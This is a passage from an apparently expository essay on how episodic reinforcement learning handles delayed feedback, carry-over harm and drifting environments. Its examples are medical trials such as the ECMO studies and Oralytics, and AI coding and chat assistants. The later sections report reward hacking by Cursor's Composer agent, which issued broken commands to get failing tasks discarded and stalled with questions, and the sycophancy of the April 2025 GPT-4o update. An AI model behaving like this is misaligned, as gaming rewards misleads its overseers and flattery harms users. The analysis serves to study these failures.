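Suppose a service runs 1,000 episodes a day and each outcome arrives 30 days later. The service would start 30,000 episodes before the first outcome arrives. UCBVI calculates its policy from the data, so without new data it runs the same policy in every episode. In the two-world example, an agent that tries the untested action immediately and repeats it until a death is reported would die 30,000 times in the deadly world instead of once.

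The agent could instead take the untested action in only a share $q$ of those episodes. With 10 steps per episode, it would lose $150{,}000\,q$ in the deadly world and $150{,}000\,(1-q)$ in the good one. The two losses add up to 150,000, so minimizing regret gives no reason for caution. Dying in all 30,000 episodes adds as much regret as earning half the possible reward in all of them. Trying the action once and then waiting a month would show whether it is deadly, with at most one death, but a designer would have to choose this plan for reasons other than regret.

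Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, bound the cost of delay for UCBVI and similar algorithms. Their "lazy" method keeps the same policy until the number of recorded visits to some combination of state, action and step has grown by a factor of $1 + 1/\alpha$. If outcomes arrive after $\tau$ episodes on average, the regret is at most of order

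$$\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)R_0(K) + \frac{H^2SA\,\tau}{\ln(1+1/\alpha)},$$

where $R_0$ is the algorithm's regret bound without delay. The visit counts can trigger only about $SAH$ policy changes, times a logarithm. At each change, about $\tau$ episodes still have no recorded outcome, and each of them can have lost at most $H$.

Apart from logarithms, the extra term doesn't grow with $K$, so the average loss still tends to zero. But for 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\alpha = 1$, a delay of 30,000 episodes adds about 216 million to the regret bound, before constants and logarithms. The service could lose the maximum return of 10 in every episode for 59 years before its losses reached that total. The delay is measured in episodes, not days, so if the service expands from 1,000 to 10,000 episodes a day, the extra term becomes ten times larger even though outcomes still take a month.

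If the agent sees the states and actions immediately and waits only for the rewards, the penalty can be smaller. Howson and colleagues prove a penalty of order $HSA\tau$ for UCRL2, which is 15 million here. They also simulated a chain of 30 states with delays averaging up to 500 episodes. Regret grew in proportion to the delay, consistent with the theorem. Updating the policy whenever an outcome arrived worked best, although that method's bound has a much larger penalty, of order $H^3S^2A\tau$ for UCBVI.

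Random delays are hardly worse than fixed ones. If delays average 30,000 episodes, then with probability 0.95 at most about 31,000 episodes lack an outcome at any time in the first million. However, Howson and colleagues assume that all delays come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if successes take a day to confirm and harm takes a year to appear, in which case a dangerous policy looks safe in the early records.

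Delay adds more regret when the rewards keep changing. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose each episode's losses in advance and compares the agent with the best single policy. The lower bound on regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + H\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays. With a delay of 30,000 for every episode, the second term is 1.7 million after a million episodes and 17 million after a hundred million. The paper's algorithm matches the lower bound up to powers of $H$ and logarithmic factors.

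### Learning in batches

A month's delay also limits the agent to about 12 policy changes a year if it waits for the results of each one. But a few well-timed changes can be enough. Suppose returns are at most 1 and data from $n$ episodes reduce the optimality gap to about $1/\sqrt n$. To lose no more than $\sqrt K = 1{,}000$ per batch over a million episodes, the agent can use batches of 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 episodes, then a fifth for the rest. The number of batches grows only like $\log_2\log_2 K$.

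That calculation works for a bandit. An MDP needs more batches because the agent can't explore the later steps of an episode until it knows how to reach them. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that fixes all batch lengths in advance and achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ for large $K$ with about $H + \log_2\log_2 K$ batches, or about 14 for a million 10-step episodes. The paper also proves that any algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt K$ needs at least on the order of $H/\log_A K + \log_2\log_2 K$ batches, which is between five and six in this example.

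All the episodes in a batch can run in parallel, which suits a service with many simultaneous cases. But in the running example, the smaller terms in the regret bound keep the bound above the trivial $KH$ for about $10^{19}$ episodes. The month's delay also disrupts the schedule, because the service would finish a first batch of 1,000 episodes in one day and then need a policy for the 30,000 episodes that start before the results are in.

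### Damage that passes to the next episode

Suppose each episode is one shift in the warehouse. The robot gets a reward of 0.8 in a shift if it stops to sweep the floor and 1 if it doesn't. If it didn't sweep in the previous shift, debris lowers its reward in the current shift by 0.5, whether or not it sweeps this time.

On any given floor, not sweeping earns 0.2 more than sweeping, so a robot that never sweeps has no regret, even though it earns only 0.5 per shift. A robot that always sweeps earns 0.8 but has a regret of 0.2 per shift, because regret compares it with a robot that skips sweeping and still finds a clean floor every time.

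Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different comparison. Let $r_k(a_1,\dots,a_k)$ be the reward in episode $k$, which may depend on every action so far. Then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[r_k(a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},a) - r_k(a_1,\dots,a_k)\big],$$

$$\mathrm{PolicyRegret}(K) = \max_a \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[r_k(a,\dots,a) - r_k(a_1,\dots,a_k)\big],$$

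with expectations if the agent acts at random. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so the comparison includes the floor that the other policy would have left behind.

| Over a million shifts | Total reward | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sweep | 800,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Never sweep | 500,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by worsening the results of the alternatives it is compared with. If an action makes the next episode go badly no matter what the agent does in it, an agent that keeps taking that action will soon do no worse than any alternative.

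No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. The proof uses an environment where only the first action has any effect. The agent has two actions, and taking one of them in the first episode reduces all later rewards from 1 to 0. For any algorithm, the ruinous action could be the one it is more likely to take first. Its expected policy regret over a million episodes is then at least about 500,000, while its ordinary regret is zero. As in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the first action can do permanent damage, and restarting doesn't help because each new episode begins in the damaged environment.

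If the effects of an action wear off after $m$ episodes, there is a simple remedy. The agent keeps the same action for a block of $b$ episodes, with $b > m$, and an ordinary bandit algorithm treats the block's average reward as a single result. Only the first $m$ episodes of a block can reflect earlier choices. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, its policy regret is at most

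$$b\,R(K/b) + \frac{Km}{b} + b.$$

In the warehouse, blocks of 47 shifts average at most 0.51 without sweeping and at least 0.79 with it, so the algorithm can learn that sweeping is better. Arora and colleagues use EXP3, a standard algorithm that chooses actions at random and favours those with good results. EXP3 with these blocks has a policy regret of at most about 43,000 for two actions and a million episodes. If the damage lasted for 1,000 episodes, the best block length would be about 7,400 and the bound about 410,000, but if the damage were permanent, no block would be long enough.

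Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study policy regret in episodes with many states, where an opponent responds to the learner's policies. Limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to keep policy regret low, because the opponent could respond completely differently to two similar policies. The learner might then have to try policies one at a time, and the running example has $5^{100}$ of them. If the opponent has limited memory, follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar policies, policy regret can grow like $\sqrt K$. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves a similar result for a learner that sees only part of the state, including against an opponent whose memory fades gradually.

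### When the environment responds to the policy

Pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are common, even if none of them is acting as the cars' adversary. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this by letting the MDP depend on the deployed policy $\pi$, so that deploying $\pi$ produces the MDP $M(\pi)$. A policy $\pi$ is performatively optimal if no other policy $\pi'$ does better in $M(\pi')$ than $\pi$ does in $M(\pi)$. It is performatively stable if no other policy does better than $\pi$ in $M(\pi)$.

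The two can differ even with one state and two actions. In an example based on theirs, a learner takes action a with probability $\theta$ and action b otherwise. Action a then earns $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and action b earns $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. The average reward is highest at $\theta = 1/4$, where it is 0.525. But under this policy b earns 0.55 and a only 0.45, so a learner that retrains on the resulting data will switch to b. Once it always takes b, both actions earn 0.5 and it has no reason to switch back. Always taking b is therefore stable and has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is 0.025 per step.

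Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be so large that the guarantee covers only a policy that almost ignores reward. With 10 states, 5 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and sensitivities of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the penalty is about two million even for the most evenly spread policy, while the total reward can't exceed 10. Much smaller penalties worked in their grid-world simulations, but retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded abruptly.

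*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) allows the environment to adjust slowly, so its present behaviour also depends on earlier policies. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still converges. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this line of work for settling for stable policies and seeks the optimal one instead.

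Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly to the deployed policy and lets the learner draw a policy at random before each episode. The average policy can then become locally stable in any environment, meaning that it can't be improved when states are weighted by how often the learner already visits them. Full stability may be impossible. In Mandal's counterexample, the agent must survive a chain of steps, each with one safe action and one that may lead to a trap. The chain has two versions, with the safe action swapped, and the environment always uses the version in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

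Suppose the chain has 10 steps and the wrong action is fatal 20 percent of the time. The agent's best policy is to choose at random at each step, which gives it a 35 percent chance of survival. If small variations around this policy make each version of the environment occur half the time, a policy that always took the first action would appear to survive 55 percent of the time, so the random policy isn't stable. But if the agent deployed that alternative, the environment would make the first action dangerous, and the chance of survival would be 11 percent. Stability has the same flaw as ordinary regret, because it evaluates the alternative policy in an environment that the policy would have changed.

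### When the environment drifts

An environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, as when someone waxes the warehouse floor. The best policy may then differ from one episode to the next. Dynamic regret compares each episode's policy with the best policy for that episode. A bound on it has to depend on how much the environment changes, and Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, measure this by

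$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\max_{s,a}\big|r_h^{k+1}(s,a)-r_h^k(s,a)\big| + \max_{s,a}\big\lVert P_h^{k+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^k(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1\right).$$

For large $T$, their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, has a dynamic regret of at most order

$$(SA\Delta)^{1/3}\,H\,T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound is the same except that it has $H^{2/3}$ in place of $H$.

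If waxing the floor raises the risk of a fall from 10 to 50 percent, each step's transition probabilities change by 0.8 in total, which adds 8 to $\Delta$ for a 10-step episode. With 10 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, one such change gives a regret bound of about 3.4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 3.4 per episode, out of a possible 10. After 25 such changes, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of 10 per episode. If the changes continue at a steady rate, both $\Delta$ and the regret bound grow in proportion to $T$.

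RestartQ-UCB handles change by periodically discarding all its data. For $\Delta = 8$ and a million episodes, it restarts about 50 times. Each time, it resets every action to the highest possible value, including actions that have killed it before. An agent that permanently drops a fatal action avoids these deaths, but it can't find out if the action later becomes safe. Choosing the number of restarts requires knowing $\Delta$ in advance. A second version learns how often to restart, which adds a term of order $(HT)^{3/4}$ to the regret bound, or about a million here.

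Dynamic regret doesn't solve the problem of carry-over. When the robot stops sweeping, the floor changes once and then stays dirty, so $\Delta$ is small. Not sweeping is the best action on a dirty floor, so the robot has no dynamic regret even though it loses 0.3 per shift.

### Losses that outlast the episode

If harm continues after step $H$, the simplest correction is to include the later loss in the return, as with a penalty for death. But a fixed penalty is too small if an accident can prevent all later episodes. Suppose a new method raises the return from 0.6 to 0.7 per episode but has a one-in-a-thousand chance in each episode of an accident that closes the whole warehouse. If the accident is counted as one ruined episode, it barely lowers the average return. But if a million episodes were planned, the warehouse would close after about 1,000 of them, with a total return of about 700,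 compared with 600,000 for the old method.

A designer can also lengthen the episode to include the later harm. This makes the return more accurate but delays feedback. At 1,000 episodes a day, extending each episode from 30 days to 300 raises the number that start before the first outcome is known from 30,000 to 300,000. If the effects never end, the episode has to cover the agent's whole lifetime, so there is no second episode to learn from.

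### A test for a proposed episode

A designer can check a proposed episode in four steps:

1. List what the agent observes at the start, and use past records to test whether actions in earlier episodes help to predict the outcome once the starting state and the present actions are known. If they do, something carries over that the agent can't see.
2. Keep one policy for a long block of episodes, then switch to another. If results shift gradually after each switch, the environment is probably responding to the policy. If they shift without a switch, it is probably changing for other reasons.
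3. Count the episodes that will start before the slowest serious harm comes to light, and multiply by the worst loss in one episode. If the total is unacceptable, use the new policy in only a few episodes until the outcomes arrive.
4. Trace the worst possible episode beyond its last step, and ask whether it could make later episodes worse or prevent them. Past records can't settle this, because the worst episode may not have happened yet. If the damage could be permanent, use a method designed for a single run without resets.

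## Patients as episodes

Examples in this literature often come from medicine. In their paper on policy certificates, Dann and colleagues describe drug treatment as a task "where each patient is one episode". Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, also use a treatment of fixed length as their example of an episodic problem. In the paper that introduced Uniform-PAC, Dann and colleagues give the standard warning, which is also medical: an algorithm can have the best possible regret bound and still give "the worst possible treatment" to infinitely many patients.

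### A new patient, not the same one

The model is accurate in some ways. After each patient, a new one arrives, usually in a condition unrelated to how the doctor treated the last. Lessons from earlier patients help the doctor treat later ones, and a fatal error with one patient doesn't stop the doctor from treating the next.

When each episode is a patient, however, each reset brings a new patient. A robot that falls down a stairwell in one episode still earns the rewards of all the later ones, so its average loss measures how well it does over its own life. If 20 out of a million patients die avoidably, the average loss is 0.00002 of a life per patient, but the whole loss falls on those 20.

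The two-world example shows that what is best for one patient can be very different from what is best for the whole series. Suppose the safe treatment gives each of 1,000 patients a return of 5, and an untested one gives 10 in the good world and 0 in the deadly world. Doctors put the chance of the good world at 10 percent. For the first patient, the untested treatment has an expected return of 1, far below the safe treatment's 5. For the series, trying it once has a 90 percent chance of losing 5 and a 10 percent chance of gaining 5,000. An agent that maximises the total return will therefore give the first patient a treatment that it believes is 90 percent likely to kill.

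### The ECMO trials

Doctors faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s with newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps an infant's blood through an artificial lung outside the body. Older records suggested that about 80 percent of the sickest infants died under conventional treatment, and early results with ECMO looked much better. But ECMO could cause bleeding, and it usually required surgeons to tie off an artery to the brain.

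In a trial published in 1985, Bartlett and colleagues in Michigan wanted to give as few infants as possible the worse treatment. They started with an urn containing one ball for each treatment. For each infant, they drew a ball at random to choose the treatment, then put it back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant died, they added one for the other. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died. The next ten all received ECMO and survived.

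Critics replied that one infant's outcome was almost no evidence about conventional treatment. Even if treatment had made no difference and all twelve infants had been equally likely to be the one who died, there would have been a one in twelve chance that the death occurred under conventional treatment.

O'Rourke and colleagues in Boston (1989) therefore ran a second trial in two phases. They gave infants equal chances of either treatment until four infants on one treatment had died, and then gave all later infants the other. The British trial, published in 1996 by the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, kept the chances equal throughout, and its organisers stopped recruitment early once ECMO had a clear advantage.

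| Trial | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, first phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, second phase | none treated | 1 of 20 |
| Britain | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The statistician Richard Royall argued that the Boston doctors already had good evidence for ECMO and should not have left an infant's treatment to chance. He also objected that the doctors asked for consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO. James Ware, the trial's statistician, defended the trial on the grounds that the Michigan result rested on one control infant and that the older records were unreliable. Six of the ten infants on conventional treatment survived, far more than the records predicted, which supports Ware's doubts about them. But the other four died, while all nine infants on ECMO survived.

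In the British figures, the risk of death was 59 percent with conventional treatment and 32 percent with ECMO, so each infant assigned to conventional treatment adds about 0.26 deaths to the regret, and all 92 add about 24. The 30 deaths in the ECMO group add nothing because that is the number expected with the better treatment.

Michigan's urn would not have kept regret low at these rates. If a share $x$ of infants receives ECMO in the long run, new balls for ECMO come from ECMO survivors and from deaths under conventional treatment, so

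$$x = 0.68\,x + 0.59\,(1-x),$$

which gives $x \approx 0.65$. The urn would go on assigning about 35 percent of infants to the worse treatment forever, and regret would grow in proportion to their number. It worked well in Michigan because no infant on ECMO died.

Boston's rule limits the deaths from a bad treatment, but it can pick the wrong one. At the British death rates, with infants assigned in pairs, ECMO would have reached four deaths first about 14 percent of the time. If doctors never revisited the choice, the rule would lead to an average of about 9 avoidable deaths among 200 infants and 38 among 1,000. A trial of the British size would result in about 24 for either number of infants, because it almost never picks the wrong treatment. The British-sized trial therefore leads to fewer avoidable deaths once the total number of infants exceeds about 600.

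### Prompts to brush and walk

Most recent learning systems in this field choose phone messages, where a wrong choice does far less harm. HeartSteps encourages people to walk, and Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, and Oralytics decides twice a day (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*). The main Oralytics trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, or 140 decisions per person (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*).

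A designer could count each person's 140 decisions as one episode. Oralytics instead uses a contextual bandit, so each decision is a one-step episode. The model therefore resets twice a day, although someone who is tired of prompts in the morning is probably still tired of them in the evening. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) models this carryover for HeartSteps, where too many notifications lower a user's engagement and make later ones less effective. In the worst case, as Gazi and colleagues note, the user removes the app, which leaves the system in a trap.

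Oralytics allows for such effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward for sending a prompt. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that one part of the penalty applies when a person has been brushing well and has had many prompts in the past week, and another part depends only on the number of recent prompts. This is the same remedy as a penalty for death, and it works only as well as the designers estimate the later harm.

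Every Sunday, Oralytics pooled data from all participants to update a single model. A rough calculation shows why this could help. With 16 kinds of situation and two actions, $\sqrt{SAK}$ is about 67 for one person's 140 decisions, or 48 percent of the maximum reward per decision, and about 595 for all 11,060 decisions together, or 5 percent. These figures leave out constants, and pooling assumes that what works for one person works for another. The benefit was small when Trella and colleagues re-ran the trial in a simulation built from its data. The pooled algorithm averaged 69.7 on their measure of brushing quality, and separate algorithms averaged 69.4.

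HeartSteps is moving away from treating patients as episodes. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a forthcoming trial with a separate learner for each participant. Each learner starts with a prior based on data from an earlier trial with cardiac patients. Each participant is then a single continuous run, so mistakes made with one participant don't benefit later participants during the trial.

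Oralytics monitored its trial for problems and sorted them into three levels. Red problems concerned harm to participants or to the trial's data, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, and yellow problems concerned the algorithm's ability to learn. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green problems were only recorded for later analysis. Staff also checked daily how many prompts each person had received.

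The system had three fallbacks. Each morning it prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that couldn't fetch a new schedule could follow the last one. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, it left them out of the update. The trial used all three. Two outages, in November 2023 and January 2024, affected 23 and 24 people for two days each. In another incident, staff noticed that most participants had no prompts scheduled, because a different part of the software had stopped waiting for the algorithm's reply.

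A coin toss is an acceptable fallback here because neither action is dangerous. It would not be acceptable for most drugs. Trella and colleagues note that when actions can have harmful side effects, designers restrict the available actions according to the participant's state. The protection then comes from doctors' prior knowledge rather than from the regret bound.

Trella and colleagues found evidence that Oralytics had learned to distinguish some situations. Prompts helped in the evening if a person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. They didn't help in the morning if the person was already brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance. The paper does not report the trial's primary analysis of whether prompts improved brushing.

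Many prompts came too late to help. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6 percent of the periods with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. In a new trial, Oralytics learns each person's brushing times but decides whether to send a prompt by a coin toss. Among the first 20 people to finish, the time it chose fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8 percent of periods, compared with 48.8 percent for the times people had provided. The trial has not yet shown that this better timing improves people's teeth.

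*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, a trial called PEARL with 13,463 Fitbit users. One group received no messages. The other three received a daily message, chosen at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey for another, and by a learning algorithm for the third. The algorithm pooled everyone's data and retrained weekly. After one month, the algorithm's group had gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages and 218 more than the group with random ones. In the second month these leads shrank to 210 and 147. The 210-step lead was still statistically significant, but none of the four comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test was significant.

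PEARL's algorithm was rewarded for steps in the 24 hours after each message, so weariness that built up over weeks affected the reward only through the steps people took on later days. The analysis also left out 1,522 people who withdrew and 1,511 who recorded too few days of walking. If messages drove some of them away, the step counts don't reflect it, although withdrawals were most common in the group that received no messages.

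New participants also don't always come from the same population. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, compare three HeartSteps trials. The first two enrolled 59 and 60 cardiac patients in Seattle, who walked most around midday. The third enrolled 79 overweight, sedentary adults in Southern California after the pandemic began, and they walked most in the morning and late afternoon. A policy that suited the Seattle patients could send suggestions to the California participants at the wrong hours.

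### When one patient's treatment changes the next patient's chances

Infectious diseases violate the assumption that episodes are separate. Curing one patient may prevent several others from falling ill, so a return that counts only the patient's own recovery undervalues the cure. The same return can overvalue antibiotics, because each use favours bacteria that resist the drug, which can make later patients harder to treat.

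Suppose a hospital has a reserve antibiotic that can be used 50,000 times before resistance makes it useless. Compared with the ordinary drug, it raises the chance of a cure by 50 percentage points for the one patient in ten who has a severe infection, and by 5 points for the rest. If doctors give it to everyone, it produces 4,750 extra cures before it fails, compared with 25,000 if they keep it for severe infections.

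An algorithm that treats each patient as a separate episode will give everyone the reserve drug, since that drug is the best choice for each patient while it works. When the drug stops working, the algorithm switches to the ordinary one. Its regret is zero throughout, like that of the warehouse robot that never swept the floor. Measuring resistance and adding it to the patient's starting state would help the algorithm predict cures, but wouldn't make it preserve the drug. To preserve the drug, the designer has to treat the hospital's whole future as one run, or lower the reward for each use to account for the cures it will prevent.

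Such a penalty means that most patients receive a drug slightly worse for them than the best one available. Doctors already accept this when they ration antibiotics, but it means choosing to put other patients' interests ahead of those of the patient being treated.

### What doctors owe the patient and the next one

Research ethics generally forbids that ordering in experiments. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, gaining new knowledge may never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. A patient comes to a doctor for help, and the doctor may not use that trust to sacrifice the patient's life for knowledge that would help others.

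Random assignment can be compatible with this rule. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that a trial is permissible while the expert community as a whole is uncertain which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a preference. No participant then receives a treatment the profession knows to be inferior. On this view, the Boston trial could be ethical even if its doctors favoured ECMO, provided other specialists still had good reason to doubt that it was better.

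Optimistic algorithms don't apply this limit, because they try an action as long as it could be the best. A doctor who reasoned that way would accept risk to the patient in exchange for information. Stronger guarantees don't remove the problem either. Liu and colleagues motivate their bound on every episode with clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatment as data accumulate, but that bound protects the first patients least.

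The first argument for learning fast is that later patients are just as real as earlier ones. Every infant whom ECMO saved after the British trial owed something to the families who took part. Refusing to experiment also puts patients at risk, because their doctors must then rely on habit and on records that may be as misleading as those for conventional treatment were in Boston.

There is also a self-interested argument for minimizing expected deaths. If 1,000 families knew that their infants would need treatment, but not in what order, each would want the rule with the fewest expected deaths because it would give their own infant the best chance. For each family, the average loss per episode would be the extra risk they accept. By the calculation above, these families would prefer a trial of the British size to Boston's quicker rule, even though more infants in the trial would receive the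 worse treatment.

That argument is strong for choosing a rule in advance, but real families learn their place in the queue before they consent. The parents of the second infant have no reason to accept a treatment they believe is worse just because a thousand strangers would once have agreed to the gamble, but they do have reason to accept a random choice between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. A learning algorithm can work within that limit if doctors decide which treatments are still in doubt for each patient, and an independent committee can remove a treatment once it is no longer in doubt. The algorithm will then sometimes miss the best treatment because it looked bad, and later patients will be worse off.

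## Users and conversations as episodes

A company that runs an AI assistant serves far more people than a medical trial does and usually sees only what they type, whereas the trial's organisers know who their patients are, follow them up and can stop a treatment that harms them. Users carry the effects of one conversation into the next, and assistants increasingly do too, so conversations are not fully separate episodes even though each starts on an empty screen.

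### Learning from live use

Most assistants don't learn while people use them, because the company leaves the model fixed between releases. Users' feedback can still influence the next release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. The model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in about a year.

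Some coding tools learn much faster. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Each version therefore answers roughly 25 to 33 million requests before Cursor can use its users' reactions to update it.

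In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones. After training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Together these leave the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged, so the main gain was fewer interruptions.

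Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turn users' reactions into rewards and release a new version as often as every five hours, provided it passes automated tests. They don't specify the full reward, but part of it depends on the agent's edits. When they compared versions on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

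### Short tasks come close

A Tab suggestion is nearly a one-step episode. The model receives the code before it acts, the user reacts within seconds, and one programmer's suggestions hardly affect another's. The same is true of many requests to a general assistant, such as translating a paragraph or fixing a spreadsheet formula.

The number of episodes is also enormous, at 400 million requests a day. Suppose there are a million kinds of situation and the model has two actions, showing a suggestion or staying silent. The simplified reward has a range of exactly 1, so the best possible regret for one day is of order $\sqrt{SAK}$, or about 28 million. That is 7 percent of the most the model could lose, and after 100 days it is 0.7 percent. These figures leave out constants and describe what an ideal algorithm could guarantee. UCBVI's theorem doesn't cover Tab's policy gradient method, which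 tries random variations on its current behaviour and reinforces the ones that get more reward.

Programmers can also undo most mistakes. They keep old versions of their code, so they usually lose only the time it takes to notice a bad edit and revert it. If they don't notice, the next suggestion starts from worse code, and regret measured from that point leaves out the damage. By then, Tab has already received its reward for the accepted suggestion. Whether edits persist in the code is a better measure because it gives programmers some time to change their minds. It still doesn't help with a deleted customer database or a payment to the wrong account, which restoring the code can't undo.

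Tasks are also getting longer. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer now gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect agents to work in the background and hear from the user every few hours or less often. They see this as an advantage because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit. The longer wait also gives the agent more time to do damage before anyone checks its work.

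### Episodes missing from the record

Regret counts every episode, and an agent in the standard model has no action that removes a bad one from the sum. Cursor's agent Composer, however, learned such an action during training. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent called a software tool with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoided the negative reward.

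Suppose the agent earns 1 on nine tasks out of ten and an average of −0.6 on the tenth, for an overall average of 0.84. If it issues a broken command on the tenth task, only the other nine count, and its average rises to 1 although it has done less work. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken commands as negative examples.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. This is like an agent in the two-world example that always takes the safe action, though here the designers had mistakenly made the safe action too attractive.

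Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make such tricks easier to catch, because a person who wanted working code will complain, while a simulated test only records a higher score. This is a good argument for coding, where users can tell whether they got what they wanted, but it is much weaker when the trick pleases the user or the user is unable to complain.

Users who die or are too badly hurt to return don't leave a rating. The company sees only that the conversation stopped, as it does when a satisfied user closes the window. Suppose one kind of advice gets a rating of 0.8 from every user. Another gets 0.9 from 80 percent of users and harms the other 20 percent so badly that they never rate it. The harmful advice has an average rating of 0.9 in the data, but the average would be 0.72 if missing ratings counted as zero. An algorithm that learns only from ratings will choose the harmful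 advice, and will do so more reliably as it gets more data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that failed in a way users enjoyed. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

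OpenAI blames the sycophancy on a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is the company's early assessment of its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in a post on its developer forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

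The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' reactions. A larger trial would have measured the same approval more precisely. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

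If each release is an episode, this one ended after about five days with a reset. The reset applied only to the model, so anyone who had quit a job or broken with a relative on its encouragement was still in that position afterward. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By September 2026, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

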